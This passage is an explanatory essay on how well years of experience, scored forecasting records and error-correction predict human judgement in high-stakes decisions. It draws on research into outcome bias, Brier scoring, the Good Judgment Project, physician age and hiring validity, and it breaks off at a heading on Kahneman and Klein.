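# Experience, track records and error-correction as predictors of good judgement in high-stakes decisions

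## What judgement quality is and how it is scored

People use judgement when the facts at hand do not settle a question, such as whether a bank will survive the year, whether to operate on a patient, or whether a rival government is bluffing. The quality of a judgement is how well it fits the evidence available at the time. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mainly by comparing people's predictions with what happened or with the predictions of a simple statistical formula. The results matter to companies, ministries and hospitals because they regularly hand large decisions to one person and want to know beforehand whether that person will decide well.

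A board is choosing between two candidates for a post that involves high-stakes decisions. One has worked in the field for 25 years. The other has worked in it for nine and has a file of 300 forecasts, each with a probability and a date, which an outsider has scored. Some of the forecasts were badly wrong, and the file includes what she changed afterwards. The board wants to know how well years of experience, scored accuracy and the handling of mistakes each predict accuracy on later cases, but it first needs a standard of good judgement.

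Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish two main standards. Correspondence is agreement with the facts, as when a diagnosis is right or a forecast event happens. Coherence is agreement with logic and the rules of probability. Someone who thinks a war is more likely within one year than within five has made a mistake, whatever happens. When nobody will ever learn the right answer, researchers use weaker checks such as consistency. In a 1998 experiment by Skånér, Strender and Bring, which the 2017 paper describes, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, so at least one must have been substantially wrong. Most research on who judges well uses correspondence, measured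 as accuracy over many cases.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

The outcome of a single decision is a poor test of its quality, because an operation that most patients survive may be the right choice even for a man who dies from it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, used such a case to test whether people judge a decision separately from its result. They gave 20 undergraduates a list of short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation. The students rated the decision from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 in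 an otherwise identical case, elsewhere on the list, in which the man died.

This is outcome bias, in which the result of a decision affects how an evaluator judges it, even though the evaluator already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Believing that outcomes should not count does not seem to prevent the bias. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

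The other four experiments weakened some alternative explanations for the bias. One tested whether a good result draws attention to the arguments in favour of the decision, and found that this explains the bias at most in part. Another replaced medicine with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could suspect hidden information. Students rated a man who preferred an 80% chance of $300 to a certain $200 on a scale from +30 to −30, giving him an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In a further experiment, participants predicted a physician's future competence, and their predictions were higher after good outcomes, though only by about three points on a scale of 100.

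The fifth experiment comes closest to the board's problem, because Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student decide for them. The other student had twice picked a deck to draw from, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red and half black, and the proportion in the "mystery" deck was unknown. In one version, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student make the next choice and one became less willing. After two losses, three of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the student who lost had chosen better, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch. The student who won had switched after drawing a red card, which is a reason to stay.

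Samples of undergraduates this small would be weak evidence on their own. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version, and found the bias again.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. A disaster is then some reason to suspect a bad decision, and Baron and Hershey give space-shuttle accidents as an example. A board that looks at a candidate's failed merger from the outside is often in this position. It can try to reconstruct what the candidate knew at the time, and it can also look at many of the candidate's judgements, since good and bad luck partly cancel out over a long series.

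### The Brier score

A long series of judgements helps only if the person stated each one precisely enough for an outcome to count against it. Verbal estimates are often too vague for this. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took the phrase to mean a higher probability. A scoring formula requires a number such as 30%, so it cannot be applied to "a fair chance".

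The usual formula is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone makes ten forecasts of 80% and eight of the events happen. Each of those eight forecasts adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other two adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and the average is 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens and 1, the worst possible score, if it does not.

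Many studies instead use a scale from 0 to 2, which adds the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its opposite. This doubles the score on any yes-or-no question, so the ten forecasts above score 0.32 and constant answers of 50% score 0.5. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 on this scale if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Even specialists mix up the two scales. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues uses the doubled formula for a 60% forecast that comes true but prints the result as 0.16 instead of 0.32. Scores from two sources can be compared directly only if both use the same scale.

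Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect their best (lowest) score when they state exactly what they believe. If a person believes that an event has probability p but states f, the expected score on the 0 to 1 scale is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term depends only on the belief. The second is zero when the person states that belief exactly and grows with any exaggeration or caution. Someone who believes 80% can expect a score of 0.16 if they say 80% and 0.20 if they say 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

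Raw scores do not allow a fair comparison between people who answered different questions. A forecaster who answers only easy questions, such as whether the sitting president of a stable country will still be in office next month, will score well. Researchers therefore usually standardise scores. For each question, they subtract the average score of everyone who answered it from the person's score, then average these differences across questions.

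### Calibration and discrimination

Two different abilities go into a good Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (The 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues uses "discrimination" more loosely, for giving different answers to different cases.)

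Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. Anna gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives half of the events a 90% chance, and 45 of those 50 happen. He gives the rest a 10% chance, and five of those 50 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, because events happen exactly as often as their forecasts imply. They differ only in discrimination, which is how well their forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Anna's forecasts are the same for every event, so they don't help anyone decide which ones to prepare for.

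Clara is the opposite case. She sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben but gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. She discriminates as well as he does and differs only in calibration, because she is less confident than her results justify.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | How often the events happened | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 0.09 |
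| Clara | 70% and 30% | 90% and 10% | 0.13 |

The score splits exactly into these parts. It equals 0.25, the score for stating the overall rate of 50% every time, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term for miscalibration. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) credits this decomposition to Murphy and Winkler. The discrimination term is 0.4² = 0.16 for both Ben and Clara, because the events in each of their groups happened 40 percentage points more or less often than the overall rate. The miscalibration term is zero for Ben and 0.2² = 0.04 for Clara. An employer who knows Clara's record can correct her forecasts by reading her 70% as 90%, but no arithmetic can extract information from Anna's.

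### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on who forecasts well comes from one competition. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, won. The tournament had four seasons of nine to ten months, each with over 100 questions. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, or whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first two seasons, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, ranging from 2 to 418, according to the 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues. The forecasters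 were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. They picked which questions to answer, could revise their probabilities until a question closed, and received a small payment that did not depend on accuracy. After each season the project named the top 2% "superforecasters" and invited them to work together in small teams the next season. The first group had 60 members, five from each experimental condition. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report that 743 regular participants averaged 0.30 on the 0 to 2 scale, against 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The evidence is strongest for questions of this kind, with clear answers that arrive within months.

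### Reading the statistics

Researchers mostly report how well an indicator works as a correlation, written r. It measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 0 (no tendency to rise or fall together) to 1 or −1 (a perfect straight-line relation). Among the 743 forecasters, scores on a test of abstract pattern reasoning correlated with Brier scores at r = −0.23. Lower Brier scores are better, so the negative correlation means that forecasters with higher test scores tended to be more accurate. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen forecasters is also the more accurate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rises to 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and about 86% for 0.9. The correlation between an indicator measured now and performance on different cases is the indicator's predictive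 validity.

Researchers often compare groups using a standardised difference, d. This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the online repeat of the heart-surgery case, Aiyer and colleagues found a d between 0.77 and 1.1 for the effect of the outcome on ratings. At 0.77, the average rating after a success is higher than about 78% of the ratings after a failure. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, d was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

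A measure cannot have much predictive validity unless it is reliable, meaning that a person who scores well on one set of questions also tends to score well on another. In the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty had an internal consistency of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The figure for a three-item numeracy test was only 0.11, because nearly everyone answered nearly every question correctly and the few errors were mostly noise.

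Imperfect reliability also produces regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for extreme scores to score closer to average next time. If 1,000 people each call ten tosses of a fair coin, about eleven will get nine or ten right, and those eleven will average about five on the next ten tosses. The fall is smaller when skill plays a part. If scores in two seasons correlate at 0.6, forecasters who were two standard deviations better than average in the first season should average 1.2 standard deviations better in the second. The size of the fall indicates how much of a record was luck, and Mellers and colleagues (2014) used superforecasters' second-season scores to test this.

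### What the three indicators measure

Error-correction is the least clear of the board's three indicators, because the term covers three activities. One is belief updating, which means changing a stated probability while the question is still open. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster estimating the probability that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9%. Her two changes average 28 percentage points. Both the number and the size of such changes can indicate how skilled a forecaster is.

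Another activity is admitting a mistake once the outcome is known. The last is changing the method that led to the mistake, for instance by starting to check how often leaders in a similar position have lost power. The superforecaster teams held thorough post-mortems on their successes as well as their failures, which can help with this. A person may be good at one of these activities and bad at the others. Many people admit an error and then repeat it, and an interviewer who asks for "a time you were wrong" learns mainly how well the candidate admits mistakes.

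Two in ten of a well-calibrated person's 80% forecasts will fail, so a failed forecast is not necessarily a mistake. If she overhauled her method after each failure, she would be showing outcome bias in judging her own forecasts.

A track record is a complete set of past judgements, scored against outcomes by a rule fixed beforehand. Each of the eleven lucky callers among the 1,000 coin-callers could present an impressive list, and anyone could produce one by leaving out the misses. The rule must be fixed beforehand because a forecaster who can decide afterwards what a vague prediction meant can count it as a hit. A list of successful projects on a CV does not meet this standard, and few candidates outside forecasting tournaments, weather services and betting have a record that does.

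Experience is time spent in a job or field, usually counted in years and occasionally in cases handled. It is the easiest of the three predictors to check. Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish experience, degrees, publications and other résumé items from forecasting skill, which they think only consistent performance on scored forecasts can demonstrate. Whether people with longer résumés are also more accurate therefore has to be measured.

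## Years of experience as a predictor

Researchers have compared years of experience with performance among clinical psychologists, physicians, new hires, political experts and heads of companies. The link is positive but very weak among clinical psychologists and new hires, close to zero among political experts, and often negative among physicians. Nearly all the people studied were already good enough to hold the job, so the results are a poor guide to how complete beginners would do.

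### Clinical psychology

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of whether experienced clinicians judge more accurately. The studies covered 4,607 clinicians, who made diagnoses, predicted how patients would fare, chose treatments or assessed qualities such as personality and suitability for a career. More experienced clinicians had a small advantage in accuracy (a standardised difference of d = 0.12), whereas earlier reviewers had mostly concluded that experience made no difference.

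If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group is more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Spengler and colleagues also describe the effect as a gain of almost 13% in decision-making accuracy, which sounds much larger. The figure appears to come from a common conversion that divides all clinicians into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. With d = 0.12, about 53% of the experienced clinicians and 47% of the less experienced would fall into the more accurate half, and 53 is roughly 13% more than 47. This doesn't mean that a clinician who now gets 60 diagnoses in 100 right will get 68 right with more experience.

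A follow-up on studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, produced nearly the same estimate, d = 0.16 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). Even at the top of that interval, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate only 57% of the time. Both analyses counted education as well as clinical work as experience, so they don't isolate the effect of years on the job. But Spengler and colleagues found that the effect stayed small when they divided up the studies in several ways.

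An advantage of this size could be useful to a health service that appoints hundreds of clinicians, because it would add up over many thousands of patients. It is little help to someone choosing one person.

### Years in medical practice

The results for physicians are less favourable to experience. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles that related physicians' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care. The articles contained 62 separate evaluations:

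| Result for physicians with more years | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no different on others | 13 |
| No difference | 13 |
| Better up to a point, then worse | 2 |
| Better on some outcomes, no different on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

Choudhry and colleagues counted results instead of averaging them because the studies measured performance in too many different ways. A count gives the same weight to a study of 21 physicians as to one of several thousand, and it doesn't show how large the decline is. Individual studies in the review give some idea of its size. Among 56 family physicians in a 1984 study, scores on a test about high blood pressure correlated with years since graduation at −0.55. With that correlation, the more recent graduate of any two would score higher about 69% of the time. In a 1991 study of 289 internists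 who answered questions from a certification exam, the correlation with years since certification was about −0.3.

All 12 studies that tested knowledge found a decline. They largely tested whether physicians had kept up with research. In a 1994 study, Ayanian and colleagues asked 1,211 physicians about treatments for heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely to know that aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs improve survival, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which research had by then discredited. Older physicians may have learnt to use lidocaine at medical school and had to unlearn it.

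The effect of experience is hard to separate from the effects of age and training. A physician with 30 years in practice is usually older than one with five and also trained in a different era. Choudhry and colleagues treated age and years in practice as interchangeable because the two are so closely correlated. They also raised the possibility of a cohort effect, in which physicians who trained after evidence-based medicine became standard may not fall behind as their predecessors did. Testing this would require following the same physicians for decades, which Choudhry and colleagues considered impractical.

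Selective publication could also exaggerate the decline, since researchers who found no link with age may not have reported it. To check whether the pattern came from studies that included age only as a side issue, Choudhry and colleagues looked separately at the 32 studies designed to examine physicians' characteristics. Of these, 21 found a decline on at least some outcomes and one found a partial improvement.

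An older physician who is behind on the latest guidelines may still have better judgement in a difficult case. Choudhry and colleagues accepted that this was possible but noted that nobody had tested it rigorously. In one diagnostic study from their review, Epstein and colleagues (2001) gave 278 psychiatrists a written case, and the odds of correctly diagnosing depression were 41% lower for every additional ten years of age or practice. If 75% of one group made the right diagnosis, about 64% of a group ten years older would do so. However, only about half of the psychiatrists they approached replied, and a written case leaves out what an experienced clinician might notice in person.

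### Harder cases and patient deaths

Seven of the studies that Choudhry and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes. Comparing physicians by outcomes can mislead because senior physicians may get the most difficult cases. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* (2022) describes a study of thyroid operations in which more experienced surgeons took on more complicated cases, and the researchers had to correct for this.

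Choudhry and colleagues considered a study by Norcini and colleagues (2000) the strongest of the seven. It covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and 4,546 physicians, and it adjusted for each patient's probability of dying, the type of hospital, and the physician's specialty and number of patients. Mortality was 0.5% higher for every year since the physician had graduated, with a standard error of 0.27%, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Another of the studies, of 275 heart-bypass surgeons, found a correlation of 0.22 between years in practice and death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. A third, of more than 54,000 hospital stays, found no relation between years in practice and deaths.

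These adjustments can only account for differences between patients that appear in their records. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) avoided much of this problem in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* by studying hospitalists, physicians who treat only hospital inpatients and usually work in shifts. Patients get whichever hospitalist is on duty, so senior physicians have little chance to attract the hardest cases. The researchers compared physicians within the same hospital, using 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over treated by 18,854 hospitalists. Younger and older physicians had similar patients.

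Their results, as the medical news service MDedge reports them, were:

| Age of physician | Patients who died within 30 days (adjusted) |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40 to 49 | 11.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 11.3% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% |

Mortality was 1.3 percentage points higher among patients of the oldest physicians than among patients of the youngest. If the physicians' age caused this gap, that would be about one additional death for every 77 patients. Readmissions did not vary with physicians' age. Because the physicians worked in shifts, sicker patients are unlikely to explain the gap, but it could reflect ageing, training in an earlier decade, or both.

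Among hospitalists who treated many patients, age made no difference to patient mortality. In Harvard Medical School's account of the study, Tsugawa calls age "inconsequential so long as they treat a high volume of patients". This suggests that recent cases matter more than years since graduation. Alternatively, physicians whose abilities have declined may tend to cut their hours, so the older physicians who still see many patients would mostly be the sharper ones.

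The number of cases a person has handled is also an inconsistent predictor of performance. Higher numbers are associated with better results mainly in surgery and other procedures. In *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* (2025), patients of clinicians who saw few nursing-home residents did about as well as patients of those who saw many.

Other recent studies have mixed results. A survey of physicians in Saudi Arabia, *Knowledge and Treatment of Asymptomatic Hyperuricemia Versus Gout Among Physicians* (2025), found that more experienced physicians had higher scores for good practice. It also found higher scores among physicians who had not attended courses on the condition, which is a reason to treat its results with caution. *Assessing Physicians' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Cervical Cancer Prevention* (2026), a survey of 408 physicians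 in Lahore, found good practice most often among those with one to five years of experience (65%), followed by those with five to ten (62%). Both surveys rely on physicians' self-reports. A 2025 review, *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?*, still cites the work of Choudhry and of Tsugawa for the claim that older physicians' patients may do worse.

### Experience before hiring

Research on hiring comes closer to the board's problem, because it concerns the experience people have before they start a job. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 81 samples. Experience before hiring correlated at 0.06 with later job performance, across 44 samples and 11,785 workers. At that correlation, the more experienced of two new hires performs better about 52% of the time. Experience correlated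 at 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with leaving the company.

"Years of experience" is a crude measure, because someone may have spent ten years on routine work that has little to do with the new job. Van Iddekinge and colleagues therefore looked separately at experience with tasks, jobs or occupations relevant to the new position, but the correlation with performance rose only to 0.07. Experience with specific tasks did predict performance in training, although few studies had measured this. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*, Van Iddekinge says that neither the amount nor the type of experience had much to do with later performance.

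*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared this figure with those for other ways of choosing employees. It adjusted the correlations for the unreliability of performance ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. The last column below converts each correlation into a chance, assuming bell curves as before.

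| Selection method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that the higher scorer of two performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers by a common standard. Of the 25 methods for which Sackett and colleagues could make a new estimate, only a personality test of openness to experience was a worse predictor than years of experience.

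An influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter gave experience a correlation of 0.18 with job performance. That figure came mostly from studies of how long people had been in their current jobs. Those people had learnt that particular job and stayed in it, perhaps because they were good at it. A board choosing among applicants needs to know about experience gained elsewhere, so Sackett and colleagues replaced the old figure with the 0.07 found by Van Iddekinge and colleagues.

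*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lowered the figure for mental ability tests again, to 0.23. Critics think the new estimates for these tests are too low, because Sackett and colleagues left out a common statistical correction and did not account for job complexity. The dispute hardly affects the estimate for experience, to which Van Iddekinge and colleagues had not applied that correction either.

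The average correlation is 0.07, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 0.11. If it follows a bell curve, the correlation would be above about 0.21 in one workplace in ten and below −0.07 in another one in ten. An employer with good records could work out the correlation for its own workplace.

Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which also reflect qualities such as effort and getting along with colleagues. Supervisors are probably also prone to outcome bias when they rate someone's decisions. The ratings therefore measure something broader than judgement quality, and experience could predict judgement alone somewhat better or worse than these figures indicate.

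### Range restriction

Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired. If they hired mainly experienced people, those people will differ less in experience than the applicants did, which weakens the correlation between experience and performance. This problem, called range restriction, is also why height is a poor guide to success among professional basketball players, nearly all of whom are tall.

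Suppose experience and performance would correlate at 0.12 among all applicants, but a company hires only the more experienced half. The standard deviation of experience among those hired would be about 60% of its value among all applicants, which would lower the correlation to about 0.07. The correlation among applicants could therefore, in principle, be somewhat stronger than the weak one found in the hiring studies.

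But employers rarely hire on experience alone. They may choose people mainly by interview, and people who interview well may tend to be more experienced. Sackett and colleagues show that this indirect selection narrows the range of experience far less than direct selection does. If the basis for hiring correlates at 0.5 with experience, the standard deviation of experience among those hired stays above 90% of its value among applicants unless the employer rejects more than nine applicants in ten. Sackett and colleagues also corrected for a harsh case, in which the correlation is 0.5 and only one applicant in 20 is hired, and this raised the figure for experience from 0.07 to 0.08. Three studies in the meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues had data on the actual narrowing, which was about 5%.

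So range restriction probably hides very little predictive power. Even in the example where companies hire purely on experience, the corrected correlation of 0.12 would mean that the more experienced of two applicants performs better only 54% of the time.

Selection can hide the value of experience in another way, which these corrections don't remove. A company may hire someone with little experience only if she is exceptional in some other respect. Its inexperienced staff will then be unusually able, and may perform as well as their experienced colleagues even if experience helps everyone. The same thing happens on a shortlist. If one candidate has nine years of experience and another has 25, the one with nine probably impressed the recruiters in some other way. For a choice between these two, the weak correlation among people who have already been selected is therefore the more relevant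 one, but it would be a bad guide to whether the board should consider people with no experience at all.

### Early gains and a plateau

A low correlation between years of experience and accuracy is compatible with a large benefit from the first years in a job, because learning often isn't linear. Suppose a profession's members are spread evenly over 40-year careers, and their accuracy rises steadily by one standard deviation in the first two years and then stays the same. A veteran would be more accurate than someone on their first day 76% of the time. Yet the correlation across the profession would be only about 0.04, because 95% of its members are past the point where more years help.

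Some evidence suggests that real careers look like this. *The effect of clinical experience on the error rate of emergency physicians* (Berk, Welch and Levy, 2008) used seven years of case reviews from one emergency department, in which reviewers had examined 829 cases and identified 374 errors by physicians. After correcting for the number of patients each physician treated, the study found that physicians who had finished their training at least 1.5 years earlier made errors at about two-thirds the rate of newer colleagues (relative risk 0.66, confidence interval 0.48 to 0.91). The physicians' age made no difference. The exact threshold is not very reliable, because all the data came from one department and reviewers saw only a selection of its cases.

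Beginners also make more errors when reading X-rays. In a 2007 study cited by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Experience is key to fewer errors in radiograph interpretations*, early trainees made major errors on 1% to 1.5% of images, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% for more experienced radiologists. How long people keep improving with experience depends largely on how soon and how clearly they learn of their mistakes.

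Some studies found that performance eventually falls. A 1976 study by Rhee of 454 physicians in Hawaii, included in the review by Choudhry and colleagues, found the most appropriate care among those with six to 15 years in practice. Physicians with fewer or more years did worse. In a 1994 study of breast cancer treatment by Hynes, the choice of surgery improved up to about 14 years in practice and then got worse. Evidence on surgeons' age is less clear about whether young surgeons do worse. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* (2022), a meta-analysis, gives a mortality ratio of 1.14 for older surgeons compared with middle-aged ones, but only 1.02 for young surgeons. Results varied considerably among the studies of older surgeons, and the meta-analysis found no clear differences in major complications.

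A change that comes early and then stops is not always an improvement. *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan* (2025) compares how often physicians provided care that has little or no benefit for the patient. Physicians in their forties provided 2.0 more such services per 100 patients each year than those under 40. The difference from the under-40 group was about the same for physicians in their fifties (2.3) and those over 60 (2.1), so it did not keep growing with age.

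In ordinary jobs, experience from previous jobs seems to help most at the start. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that it predicted performance somewhat better when workers had just begun a new job, although few studies had looked at this. This may be because experienced recruits already know what others have to learn in their first months, after which the difference shrinks.

The difference between nine and 25 years of experience probably isn't important to the board's choice, because both candidates are likely to be past the early gains. A difference between no experience and two years may be important. If the field has changed a great deal, the board could also ask the candidate with 25 years when she last changed how she works.

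### Political experts

Political experts make the kind of judgement that is hardest to learn from experience, because outcomes may take years to become known and similar situations are rare. Philip Tetlock studied these experts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They had about 12 years of relevant work experience on average, and many had doctorates. They gave Tetlock more than 80,000 probabilities, typically for whether something, such as a country's economic growth, would stay about the same, increase or decrease.

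Years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy. Having a doctorate did not help noticeably either, nor, more surprisingly, did access to classified information. One possible explanation for the latter is that many of the questions were about events years away, and secret reports about the present may be of little use in predicting them.

Range restriction is a reasonable objection here too, because nearly everyone in the study was an established professional. Two of Tetlock's comparisons help to answer it. Experts who forecast outside their own specialism were about as accurate as the specialists, while undergraduates who had read only a short briefing were clearly worse than either. So some knowledge of politics helps, but further knowledge seems to stop improving accuracy well before a person becomes a specialist, which again looks like an early gain followed by a plateau.

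Tetlock's study measured forecasts, so it didn't measure other skills an experienced diplomat may have, such as knowing whom to call in a crisis or how to phrase an offer so that the other side can accept it. But his results are a reason not to assume that she can also predict what will happen next.

### Presidents and chief executives

Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist, argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that a president's foreign policy experience matters even when the advisers are experienced. A president who knows the field can recognise when a plan depends on a weak assumption, and advisers who expect difficult questions have a reason to prepare better plans. An inexperienced president has to delegate more and is less able to check the results. Experienced advisers may then make matters worse, because they are confident and nobody above them can challenge them.

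Saunders compares the two American wars against Iraq. George H. W. Bush, president during the 1991 war, had been vice president, director of the CIA and ambassador to the United Nations. His son George W. Bush, who ordered the invasion in 2003, had been governor of Texas. Several of the same people advised both, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, so the advisers' experience can't easily explain why the father's government planned its war more carefully than the son's did.

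Saunders still compares only two decisions. The wars also had different aims, because the first was meant to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and the second, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, was meant to overthrow the Iraqi government. There have been fewer than 50 American presidents, so a critic can easily find a pair that suggests the opposite. James Buchanan had been secretary of state and a diplomat in Russia and Britain, and historians usually rank him among the worst presidents. Abraham Lincoln, who followed him, had served one term in Congress. Saunders's main contribution is to explain how experience could improve a leader's decisions, but nobody has scored enough presidential decisions to say how large the effect is.

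In *Experience Matters?* (2015), Monika Hamori and Burak Koyuncu studied the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Companies whose chief executive had already held that job elsewhere performed worse than those with a first-time chief executive. Hamori and Koyuncu suggest that experienced chief executives bring habits from their old company that don't suit the new one.

The objection about harder cases applies here too. A company in trouble may look for someone who has done the job before, and its later results may be poor whoever takes over. Researchers can adjust for a company's past profits, but a board often knows about problems that don't yet show in the accounts. People who have been chief executives before also usually come from outside the company, so the comparison partly measures the difference between outsiders and insiders. And since everyone who runs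 a company of this size has long experience of management, the study can't show how someone with none would do.

Saunders's argument is also about a different kind of experience. The elder Bush knew the subject his advisers were briefing him on. A chief executive who moves to a new company knows the role but may know less about the business than the managers who report to him, so he may be in the position Saunders describes for an inexperienced president.

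## When feedback turns experience into skill

Emergency physicians made clearly fewer errors once they were 18 months out of training, whereas years of experience made almost no difference to the accuracy of Tetlock's political experts. Psychologists mostly attribute this difference to what people can learn from their cases. An emergency physician treats thousands of patients, and some of her mistakes become obvious within hours. A political expert has far fewer cases to learn from and waits much longer to see the outcomes.

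### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The best-known version of this explanation comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it if they saw no problem. He also admired research on nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Some of the signs they relied on were not yet in the medical literature.

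Daniel Kahneman started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each candidate and could foresee how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), account for both experiences with one argument, which runs roughly as follows:

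1. A skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation (a cue) reminds the person of what usually follows, and the answer comes to mind without any calculation.
2. The answer can only be reliably right if the cue really does tend to go with that outcome, so the environment must contain regular cues.
3. People only learn which cues matter through enough practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.
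4. People can't reliably tell whether an intuition of theirs comes from skill, because a mistaken one can feel just as convincing.

If the premises are right, a person's confidence is a poor reason to trust her intuition. Whether to trust it depends on how regular the environment is and what chance she had to learn its regularities, and long experience helps only if it gave her that chance.

Cues can be regular enough to learn from without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others and players can learn which. A burning building probably shows early signs that it is about to collapse. Share prices are different, because if public information reliably predicted a price rise, investors would already have bought the share and raised its price. Traders can therefore learn very little from the feedback they get, even though it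 arrives within minutes.

Kahneman and Klein also treat long-term political forecasting as hopeless, and say that Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. This is probably too pessimistic, since the undergraduates in Tetlock's study did clearly worse than the experts, and participants in the Good Judgment Project later did much better than chance on questions that closed within months. Politics seems to be more regular over shorter periods.

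They also suggest that, given regular cues and good feedback, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled. But in one of their own examples, many baseball scouts paid too much attention to a player's appearance and too little to things that mattered more, despite having plenty of opportunity to learn which players succeed. The two conditions therefore seem more reliable for ruling out skill when either is missing than for guaranteeing it when both are met.

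### Where Kahneman and Klein still disagreed

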